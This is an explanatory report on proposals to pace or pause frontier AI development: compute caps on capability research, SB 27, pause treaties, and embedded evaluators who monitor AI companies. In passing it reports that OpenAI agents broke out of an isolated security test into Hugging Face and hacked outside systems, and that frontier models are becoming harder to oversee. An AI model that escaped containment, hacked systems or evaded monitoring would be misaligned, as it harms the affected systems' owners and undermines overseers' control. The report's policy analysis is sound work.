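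In November the project proposed a direct cap on the share of compute that a company can use to advance AI capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. The company also trains new models on some of the customers' output, which adds another 2% to the capability total. It then shifts most of its research compute to customers, safety work and the programs that check for misuse. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

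For the company in their example, lowering the share from 66% to 15% would cut the compute for capability research by 77%. But under a percentage cap, that amount can grow with the company's total compute. If the total grew 3.75-fold a year, the rate implied by Genewein and colleagues' estimates for hardware and spending, the company would have as much compute for capability research after about 13 months as it had before the cap. It would also have better algorithms by then. A regulator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to lower the percentage every year or cap the amount itself.

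A company could also raise its allowance by renting more processors to serve customers, because the 15% would apply to a larger total. That would at least give the public more access to AI. But under the same percentage, a company that already served many customers could do much more research than a laboratory with few.

The one-year estimate also depends on timing and compliance. No government is likely to impose a cap by January, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. The delay would be shorter if companies could relabel research as something else or move it to compute that the auditors did not count.

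### What counts as capability research

Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experimenting with algorithms, generating and filtering training data, training better models, and using AI within the company to do any of these. The definition is strict because much research improves both capability and safety. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

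In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a workable definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, that slowdown should hold even if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the restriction. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

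The simplest definition that meets all three requirements counts everything an AI company does as capability research. Westover and Sheffield reject it because companies could then not move compute to safety work or to serving customers, and customer access spreads both the benefits of AI and knowledge of what it can do. They ignore activities that use little compute, but otherwise prefer to count too much rather than too little. Useful safety research that also improves models would therefore compete for the same 15% as everything else, and a company short of research compute might drop it first.

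The August plan avoided much of this difficulty because it would have required companies to publish all code and results from the compute they labelled as safety work, with limited exceptions. A company would then gain little by labelling valuable capability research as safety work, because its rivals could read it. Some research, such as studies of how to get past a model's safeguards, would help attackers if published, so someone honest would need to judge the exceptions.

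### Auditing compute use

Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, perhaps every two weeks. Each company would log every job on its processors, including who ran it, on what kind of chip, for how long and with which model or data. It would convert usage on different chips into a common unit and classify each job with a mixture of AI and human review. An outside auditor would then check the totals.

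The account would describe about 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If 10% of the compute classified this way actually went to capability research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45% in a single report but more than 90% over four. Readers would still have to recognise the project from its description.

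In the fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic auditing would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported using the 15% allowed by the cap might be using 21%, which is 40% more.

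Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other speed limit depends on the same records. To enforce a waiting period, for example, an auditor has to know that no processor in the company is running the new model for research, and has to rule out hidden data centres and research done through another company's model. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its own compute allocation, so companies can start voluntarily, but a company's own figures cannot reassure its rivals until an outsider has checked them.

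### When overhang cancels the delay

A limit can lose some or all of its effect after it ends, because an overhang builds up while it is in force. Suppose a rule pauses all new training runs for 12 months but lets research continue. Researchers keep finding better methods, and when the rule ends they can use all of them in the next model.

The table shows when companies would reach two levels of capability under the rule, if they would have reached them in months 9 and 18 without it. It assumes that training takes no time and progress depends only on research.

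| Research during the 12 months | Level due in month 9 | Level due in month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | month 12 | month 18 |
| Continues at half speed | month 15 | month 24 |
| Stops | month 21 | month 30 |

If research continues at full speed, the rule delays the lower level by three months and doesn't delay the higher one at all. It may do harm, because a year's progress arrives at once and nobody has been able to study the models that would have come in between. The unused methods could also leak to another developer.

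In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The better reason for the delay is that Anthropic can use the six weeks to secure its systems.

A cap on research compute slows the research itself, so less progress builds up while the cap is in force, but the processors remain in place. If a government lifted a 15% cap overnight, the company in Larsen and Dean's example could increase its research compute 4.4-fold the next day. Raising the cap in steps would spread out that increase. The value of the delay would then depend on how people had used the time. Safety methods that still work on the next generation of models remain useful even if capability later catches up with its old trend.

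### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026 California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a research cap with a waiting period. The bill's sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe how the bill would work in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

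Both limits would start on 1 April 2027 and cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months. Such a company could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development. After changing a frontier model, it would also have to wait a set time before using the model to automate frontier research or its output to improve how the company builds models. During the wait, the company could continue training and testing the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security.

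The waiting period runs from the company's last change to the model, so a company could not avoid it by improving its models in small steps. The bill as introduced leaves both the cap and the length of the wait blank. A 15% cap and a 90-day wait would be a major intervention, while a 60% cap and a one-week wait would have little effect.

Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow research immediately and the wait to matter more once AI does all the research, as the equation above also suggests. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways and require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, how they use compute and how much AI speeds up their employees' work.

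Lifland and colleagues are most worried about the bill's exemption for models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They think training methods have probably improved so fast that a new model just under that threshold can outperform the older, larger models that a company could still use under a wait of several months. The company could then do its research with small new models, and the wait would barely slow that research. The spending test has a similar weakness because it counts only work on models above the threshold.

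Independent checks of the monthly reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not carry out its own audits before then. Each company could choose how to count its operations, and a company with many kinds of chip could assign them in a way that made its research share look small. Fines could reach $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue per violation per day, whichever is greater. Whether the fines would deter the largest companies probably depends on that percentage.

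An April start would be very fast for a legislature, but it may still come after the events the bill is meant to slow. One member of the AI Futures Project thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by May 2027, and several colleagues put the date later that year. Congress could also intervene. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when Becker introduced his bill.

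In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27 but says he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried too much that officials might apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the lack of time makes that risk worth taking. He also reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but has doubts about limiting companies by their share of compute.

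### Leicht's three kinds of pacing

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. As a result, opponents attack measures that supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits they could not deliver. He separates limits on inputs such as compute, safety gates that a company must pass before going further, and speed limits that cap progress in a given time. He would use all three in sequence. Limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he thinks they are also fairly easy to game.

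Leicht argues that people who oppose most safety regulation should still consider pacing AI development. If AI advances too quickly for governments to respond, frightened politicians may shut down a company, ban new models or take control of the industry. A moderate limit could prevent that by giving cyber defenders and legislators time to keep up. He expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, and wants a workable method to be ready before they choose a crude one.

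Supporters of pacing disagree about safety gates. Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. With strong commercial pressure and no clear standard, assessors might approve dangerous models and falsely reassure the public. Westover also thinks gates act too late, because development should slow before models reach a dangerous capability level, even if that level is known exactly.

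A research cap takes effect well before development reaches any dangerous point, but it also slows a company whose models are safe. People who think the current danger is low will prefer gates, which delay a safe developer only for as long as the assessment takes. Those who distrust the assessors, or think current models are already close to dangerous, have more reason to want a cap.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust law

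David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing leading AI companies of wanting rules that protect them from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the main restrictions in SB 27 and a companion bill apply only to frontier companies, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. A start-up that spends less than $1 billion on research would face neither the cap nor the wait, and could catch up.

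Sacks has a stronger point about competition among the largest companies. If one company has four times as much compute as another, capping research at 15% of compute for both still leaves the larger company with four times as much for research, so the limit would help preserve the leader's position. All of them might also save money by spending less on the race. But Leicht observes that Sacks himself has suggested using more compute for products and less for a potentially uncontrollable research process, which is the effect a research cap would have.

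Companies cannot simply agree among themselves to go slower. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices. Even an agreement meant to protect the public may be illegal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

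On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers will have to show more than similar public statements, because companies may act alike without having agreed to, and the law generally protects them when they ask the government for regulation. A signed agreement to stay above a certain pretraining loss, as OpenAI has proposed, would be easier to challenge in court.

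Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Companies would learn from guidance what the government is likely to challenge, but customers could still sue.

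Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids the problem because the company adopted it alone. A law would also avoid it, because each company would slow down to obey the government and wouldn't need a promise from its rivals.

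## Pausing or halting development

A pause stops some defined kind of AI development, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met, whereas a research cap or a waiting period only slows the development of more capable models. A pause in building a bridge ends when engineers have fixed the fault, but frontier AI has no specification that a fix could satisfy, so anyone who proposes a pause has to say what would end it and who would decide.

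### The main proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Companies and outside experts would spend the time agreeing on safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought its proposal did too little, and he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt.

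No leading company announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, where countries agreed to study frontier models but did not agree to stop building them.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, called in *Close the Gates* (2024) for an "indefinite hard limit" on the compute used to train a neural network and on how fast the network runs. He pointed out that humanity has already chosen not to pursue human cloning and some other technologies.

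A later version of the plan, Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, would initially cap the total computation behind any model output at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the speed of any model at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. By Aguirre's earlier estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second to handle text at human speed, so the second cap would let one system do the work of at least 10,000 such models. Aguirre intends the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence. To discourage AGI, he relies more on making developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous.

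In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement did not set a compute limit or say who would enforce the ban.

The following month, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published a draft treaty that fills in both, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They expect the halt might have to last for decades. The AI Futures Project proposes a quicker start. Lifland writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an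 international slowdown.

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if companies refuse | Not stated beyond the minimum period |
| Aguirre | Exceeding fixed limits on total compute and running speed | Indefinitely | Governments, using the law and controls built into chips | A deliberate choice, after scientific study and global discussion |
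| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | No time limit | A coalition led by the United States and China | A decision by both governments |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development | During negotiations | The US government, by implication | A deal with China, or the failure of talks |

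### How the MIRI draft would work

The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU only requires notification, and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only techniques on an approved list. People could keep using existing models, but could not train any of them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

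Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility within 120 days. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

Those limits would not hold for long if training methods kept improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years. Someone with 16 hidden chips could then train it in two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better training methods as well. If the ban halved the annual rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale, the same thousandfold reduction would take between 12 and 13 years, but they think the halt may need to last decades.

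An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Enforcement would normally begin with trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member state with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The council might not review the attack until afterwards. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

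Member states would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but countries outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise, so a strike on a nuclear-armed one could start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to avoid. Because the council works by consensus, either of its two founding members could block a finding against itself. The main restraint on each would be fear of what the other might do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement, and suggest building up to it, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information.

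### What would end a pause

The simplest restart condition is a date. Nobody has to certify that it has been met, and a government that wants the pause to continue must say so openly. But the pause would end on that date even if researchers had learned nothing. The 2023 signatories did not say what should happen if the safety protocols were unfinished after six months. Companies could also spend the pause preparing larger training runs, which would create an overhang.

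A safety milestone avoids that problem if someone can tell when developers have reached it. Scher and colleagues suggest the conditions might include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious AI project under global monitoring. Technical staff would advise, but the United States and China would each have a veto over raising the limits. Either country could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute.

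The evidence would also be hard to get. Researchers could show that their methods work on old models and on new ones below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but they would need to know whether the methods work on far more capable models, which nobody could legally train. Carlsmith prefers restraints that apply again at every new level of capability, with a realistic way to pass each one, to a single pause during which researchers solve the problem. Three tenfold increases would take a limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If examiners studied the new models for two years after each increase, the process would take six years, but they would never have to judge models trained with more than ten times the compute of those they already knew.

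The 2025 statement requires agreement among scientists, which a survey could measure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If "broad consensus" meant that at most 10% of respondents saw so large a risk, that share would have to fall from 38% to 10%. But a survey measures general impressions. Certifying a particular system would require someone to examine it, and the people best able to do so often work for the company that built it.

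The statement's other condition, public consent, leaves open which public must consent. Congress could consent for Americans, but people in India or Nigeria would face the same risk of extinction, and people in China have no free elections through which to give or refuse consent. Most voters also cannot assess a technical argument that a system is safe. But they can say how much risk they would accept for cures or prosperity, which laboratory tests cannot determine. It therefore makes sense to require both public consent and technical evidence, as the statement does.

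Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares want to use a pause to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, until researchers are good enough to have a chance of building superintelligence safely on the first attempt. They think trial and error cannot work when the first serious error may kill everyone. They do not expect a ban to hold forever. "Can a monitoring regime last forever?", a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" because researchers would eventually find cheaper ways to build AI, or somebody would evade the ban.

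Meeting this condition would probably take decades. A child born today with enhanced intelligence would need about 25 years to become a researcher, though methods that work on adults might be faster. Psychologists could test whether such people were cleverer than anyone before them, but not whether they were clever enough for this task. The enhanced researchers might have to certify their own work, because nobody else could follow it. One way to enhance intelligence is to alter the genes of embryos, which Aguirre lists among the technologies that humanity has wisely declined to pursue.

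Lifland's fallback is different because it depends on a rival's behaviour. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. In practice, the president would judge whether talks had failed, and a president who was tired of the pause could decide early that they had.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. One precaution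 was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed these rules over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

The United States government imposed the second pause in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The decision halted 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. The government made funding available again in December 2017, when it adopted a process for reviewing each risky proposal. In May 2025 it again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while it rewrote its policy.

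Both pauses ended when there was a procedure for judging individual experiments, not when somebody had proved the research safe. An AI pause could have a similar restart condition, such as a working regulator with trained evaluators and the power to block a model. Outsiders could check this condition much more easily than whether scientists had solved alignment. But if the regulator's tests were poor, companies could restart before anyone knew how to make their models safe.

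The biologists had advantages that AI regulators lack. They could seal a dangerous organism in a laboratory or weaken it, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a security test that was supposed to isolate them. Recombinant DNA was not yet a business in 1974, so few people lost money by waiting. The government could stop gain-of-function projects by withholding funding, but AI companies get their money from investors and customers. When recombinant DNA experiments went well, biologists gained evidence that similar experiments were safe. A year without an accident is weaker evidence that AI is safe, because next year's models will have different abilities.

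### The value of being able to stop

Carlsmith argues that humanity should be able to restrain AI development. He reasons that making each generation of AI safe takes time, that in some realistic cases developers will not have enough time unless something holds them back, and that carrying on in those cases would kill or permanently disempower humanity. He therefore advises preparing the means of stopping in advance. He says that someone who accepts these premises but opposes all restraint has a plan "to die" in those cases.

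A critic could reject the second premise and expect safety research to keep up, especially if AI does much of it, but the argument requires only a realistic chance that it will not. Using the premises to justify any particular method of stopping is harder. Carlsmith's main worry is that worldwide restraint could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Keeping a system for such restraint ready carries some danger even if nobody uses it.

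He also offers a rough test of when to keep waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he estimates a risk of about 0.1% a year of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations receive.

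Suppose a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk is 20%, that is a reduction of two percentage points, and waiting easily passes the test. At 1%, the reduction is only 0.1 points, which barely meets the lower figure. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly it is falling. For the same reason, he thinks it could be a mistake to demand something like a formal proof of safety before restarting. He expects a pause of at least a few years to be worthwhile under ideal conditions, but doubts that governments could sustain one for several decades.

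### Whether a pause is infeasible and undesirable

In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

The first reason is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that such a pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the 1991 START treaty on cutting their nuclear arsenals. Lifland's plan of pausing first and negotiating afterwards could therefore easily use up the American lead before producing an agreement. A joint pause would not let China build AI first if both sides complied. Scher and colleagues think the next competitor might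 then need a couple of years to catch up, which is why they want worldwide enforcement.

If Amodei thinks a joint pause is infeasible because nobody could verify it, his own plan has a similar problem. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety, and an agreement to go slower would need many of the same checks as a pause. That agreement might still be easier to reach, because each side would give up less and gain less by cheating.

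The benefits of more advanced AI are a serious reason not to stop. About 60 million people die each year. If such AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a six-month delay would mean 300,000 more deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Under Aguirre's plan or the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models and develop many specialised ones, so they would keep some of the benefits. How much they would lose depends on how many cures need a more capable general model, which nobody knows. If the pause ended and AI turned out to be safe, most of the benefits would still arrive, but too late for people who had died in the meantime.

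Amodei's third reason gives his conclusion less support. Developers may be able to build AI safely but still be unlikely to do so at today's pace, and Amodei wants them to slow down. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Häggström pictures a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing down only delays the fall unless the driver learns where the edge is, so Häggström says the driver must stop the car.

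The value of a pause also depends on what researchers could learn during it. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth pausing for, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

This reply to the 2023 letter has become an argument for pausing now. If researchers still have so much to learn from today's models, they could study them for a year or two without anyone training stronger ones. They would eventually have little new to learn from them, though, because stronger models may fail in ways that today's do not. Carlsmith would use the pause mainly for research on real AI systems, including research done by AI.

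Researchers at MIRI doubt that early AGI systems could solve the alignment problem quickly, or that people could trust them to try. They also want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, even careful study has risks, because researchers who partly understood today's models might learn to build far more efficient ones long before they knew how to make them safe.

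### A lawsuit to stop more capable AI

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). They also want to bar AI systems from directing or independently carrying out research into more capable ones, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports.

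The non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence among five practices that the non-profits call unlawful. No statute bans either by name. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the non-profits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computers. This argument resembles California's legal definition of a nuisance.

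The plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Private groups can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as such a loss. The companies can reply that the legislature has already considered frontier AI and, in SB 53, chose to require disclosure instead of banning development. As of 13 November, no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

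If the non-profits won, the judge would have to define "more capable" precisely enough for a company to know which training runs the injunction banned. The judge would also decide when development could resume, since a California court can lift an injunction when the facts change materially. Experts for the companies would then testify that their new models were safe, and experts for the plaintiffs would dispute it. Meanwhile, developers that the non-profits had not sued, including those in China, could continue.

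## Continuous monitoring of AI companies

A waiting period, a research cap or an injunction works only if someone outside the company can tell whether it is complying. Reviews at fixed points cannot show this, because staff keep training and using new models between reviews. Continuous monitoring gives outsiders an ongoing flow of information from the company. How much it achieves depends on what information leaves the company, who receives it, how often, and what the recipient may do about it.

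### How the main methods differ

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company, and so sees more than outsiders can through other methods. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions made about it and talk directly to employees.

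| Method | What outsiders learn | Who learns it first | How often | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | How the company trains, uses and controls its models | An outside organisation | Continuously | Publish conclusions |
| Periodic audit | Whether the company followed its rules | An auditor | Usually once a year | Report failures |
| Incident report | What went wrong in a serious case | A government office | Within days of discovery | Investigate, and fine a company that reports late |
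| Whistleblower channel | What employees think the company is neglecting or hiding | A board, a regulator or the press | Unpredictably | Investigate |
| Government testing institute | What selected models can do | Government officials | Mostly around major releases | Advise the company and ministers |

Annual audits find problems late. If a company starts breaking a rule at a random point in the year, the next audit is six months away on average. If the time horizon of the best AI agents doubles every 105 days, it would more than triple in those six months. Incident reports arrive sooner, but a company can report only what it has noticed, and it is the first to judge whether an event is serious enough.

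Employees sometimes know about a danger before anything has gone wrong. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell their directors about the reports every quarter. Such protection matters in this industry because, until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of valuable shares if they criticised the company.

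Government institutes have experts and sometimes classified knowledge, but neither the UK AI Security Institute nor CAISI, its American counterpart, has its own legal power to demand a model from a company. The UK institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### Bank supervisors and resident nuclear inspectors

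Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In the United States, federal examiners must inspect every large bank on site at least once a year, and the biggest banks have permanent teams of examiners. Examiners can ask for any record. When they find a weakness, their agency can order the bank to correct it, and can also fine the bank, limit its growth or remove its managers. Most of the examiners' findings stay confidential.

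The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. An operating plant usually has at least two. They have free access to the site, and plant employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The commission moves inspectors to another plant within seven years so they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. It can also order a reactor to shut down.

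Neither system is foolproof. Examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the savings bank Washington Mutual over about five years, according to a Senate investigation, but their agency did little to force the bank to fix them. The bank, which had been providing between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue, collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. At Wells Fargo, supervisors learned in 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices but did not pursue the cause. The scandal over fake customer accounts became public six years later.

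In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors on site throughout. It had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run for almost seven more weeks. Its inspector general concluded that it allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner financially.

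In most of these cases the inspectors had enough access to find the problem, and often did, but nobody with power acted in time. Embedded evaluators at AI companies currently have less access than a bank examiner and cannot order a company to do anything. They can publish their findings, which may influence investors, customers and legislators. But even an agency with legal powers may not use them against a company that supplies much of its income, as the case of Washington Mutual's regulator shows.

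### Anthropic's commitment and the White House Accord

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. In November, he included embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. Anthropic can end its own programme at any time, whereas a law would bind both Anthropic and its rivals.

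Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

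The White House took up part of the idea on 29 September, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
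2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company corrects its faults.

Under the Accord, information goes to each company's own directors. Companies do not have to send it to the government or publish it, and the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were taking responsibility for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord mentions possible future laws.

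A board committee can still be useful because directors, unlike outside evaluators, can dismiss a chief executive. But directors also have a duty to the company, so they may be reluctant to tell anyone else about a fault that would expose it to lawsuits.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out fairly detailed terms.

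| Arrangement | Team and time | What evaluators can see | Limits on what they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with no announced end date | Internal tools and information, with access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |
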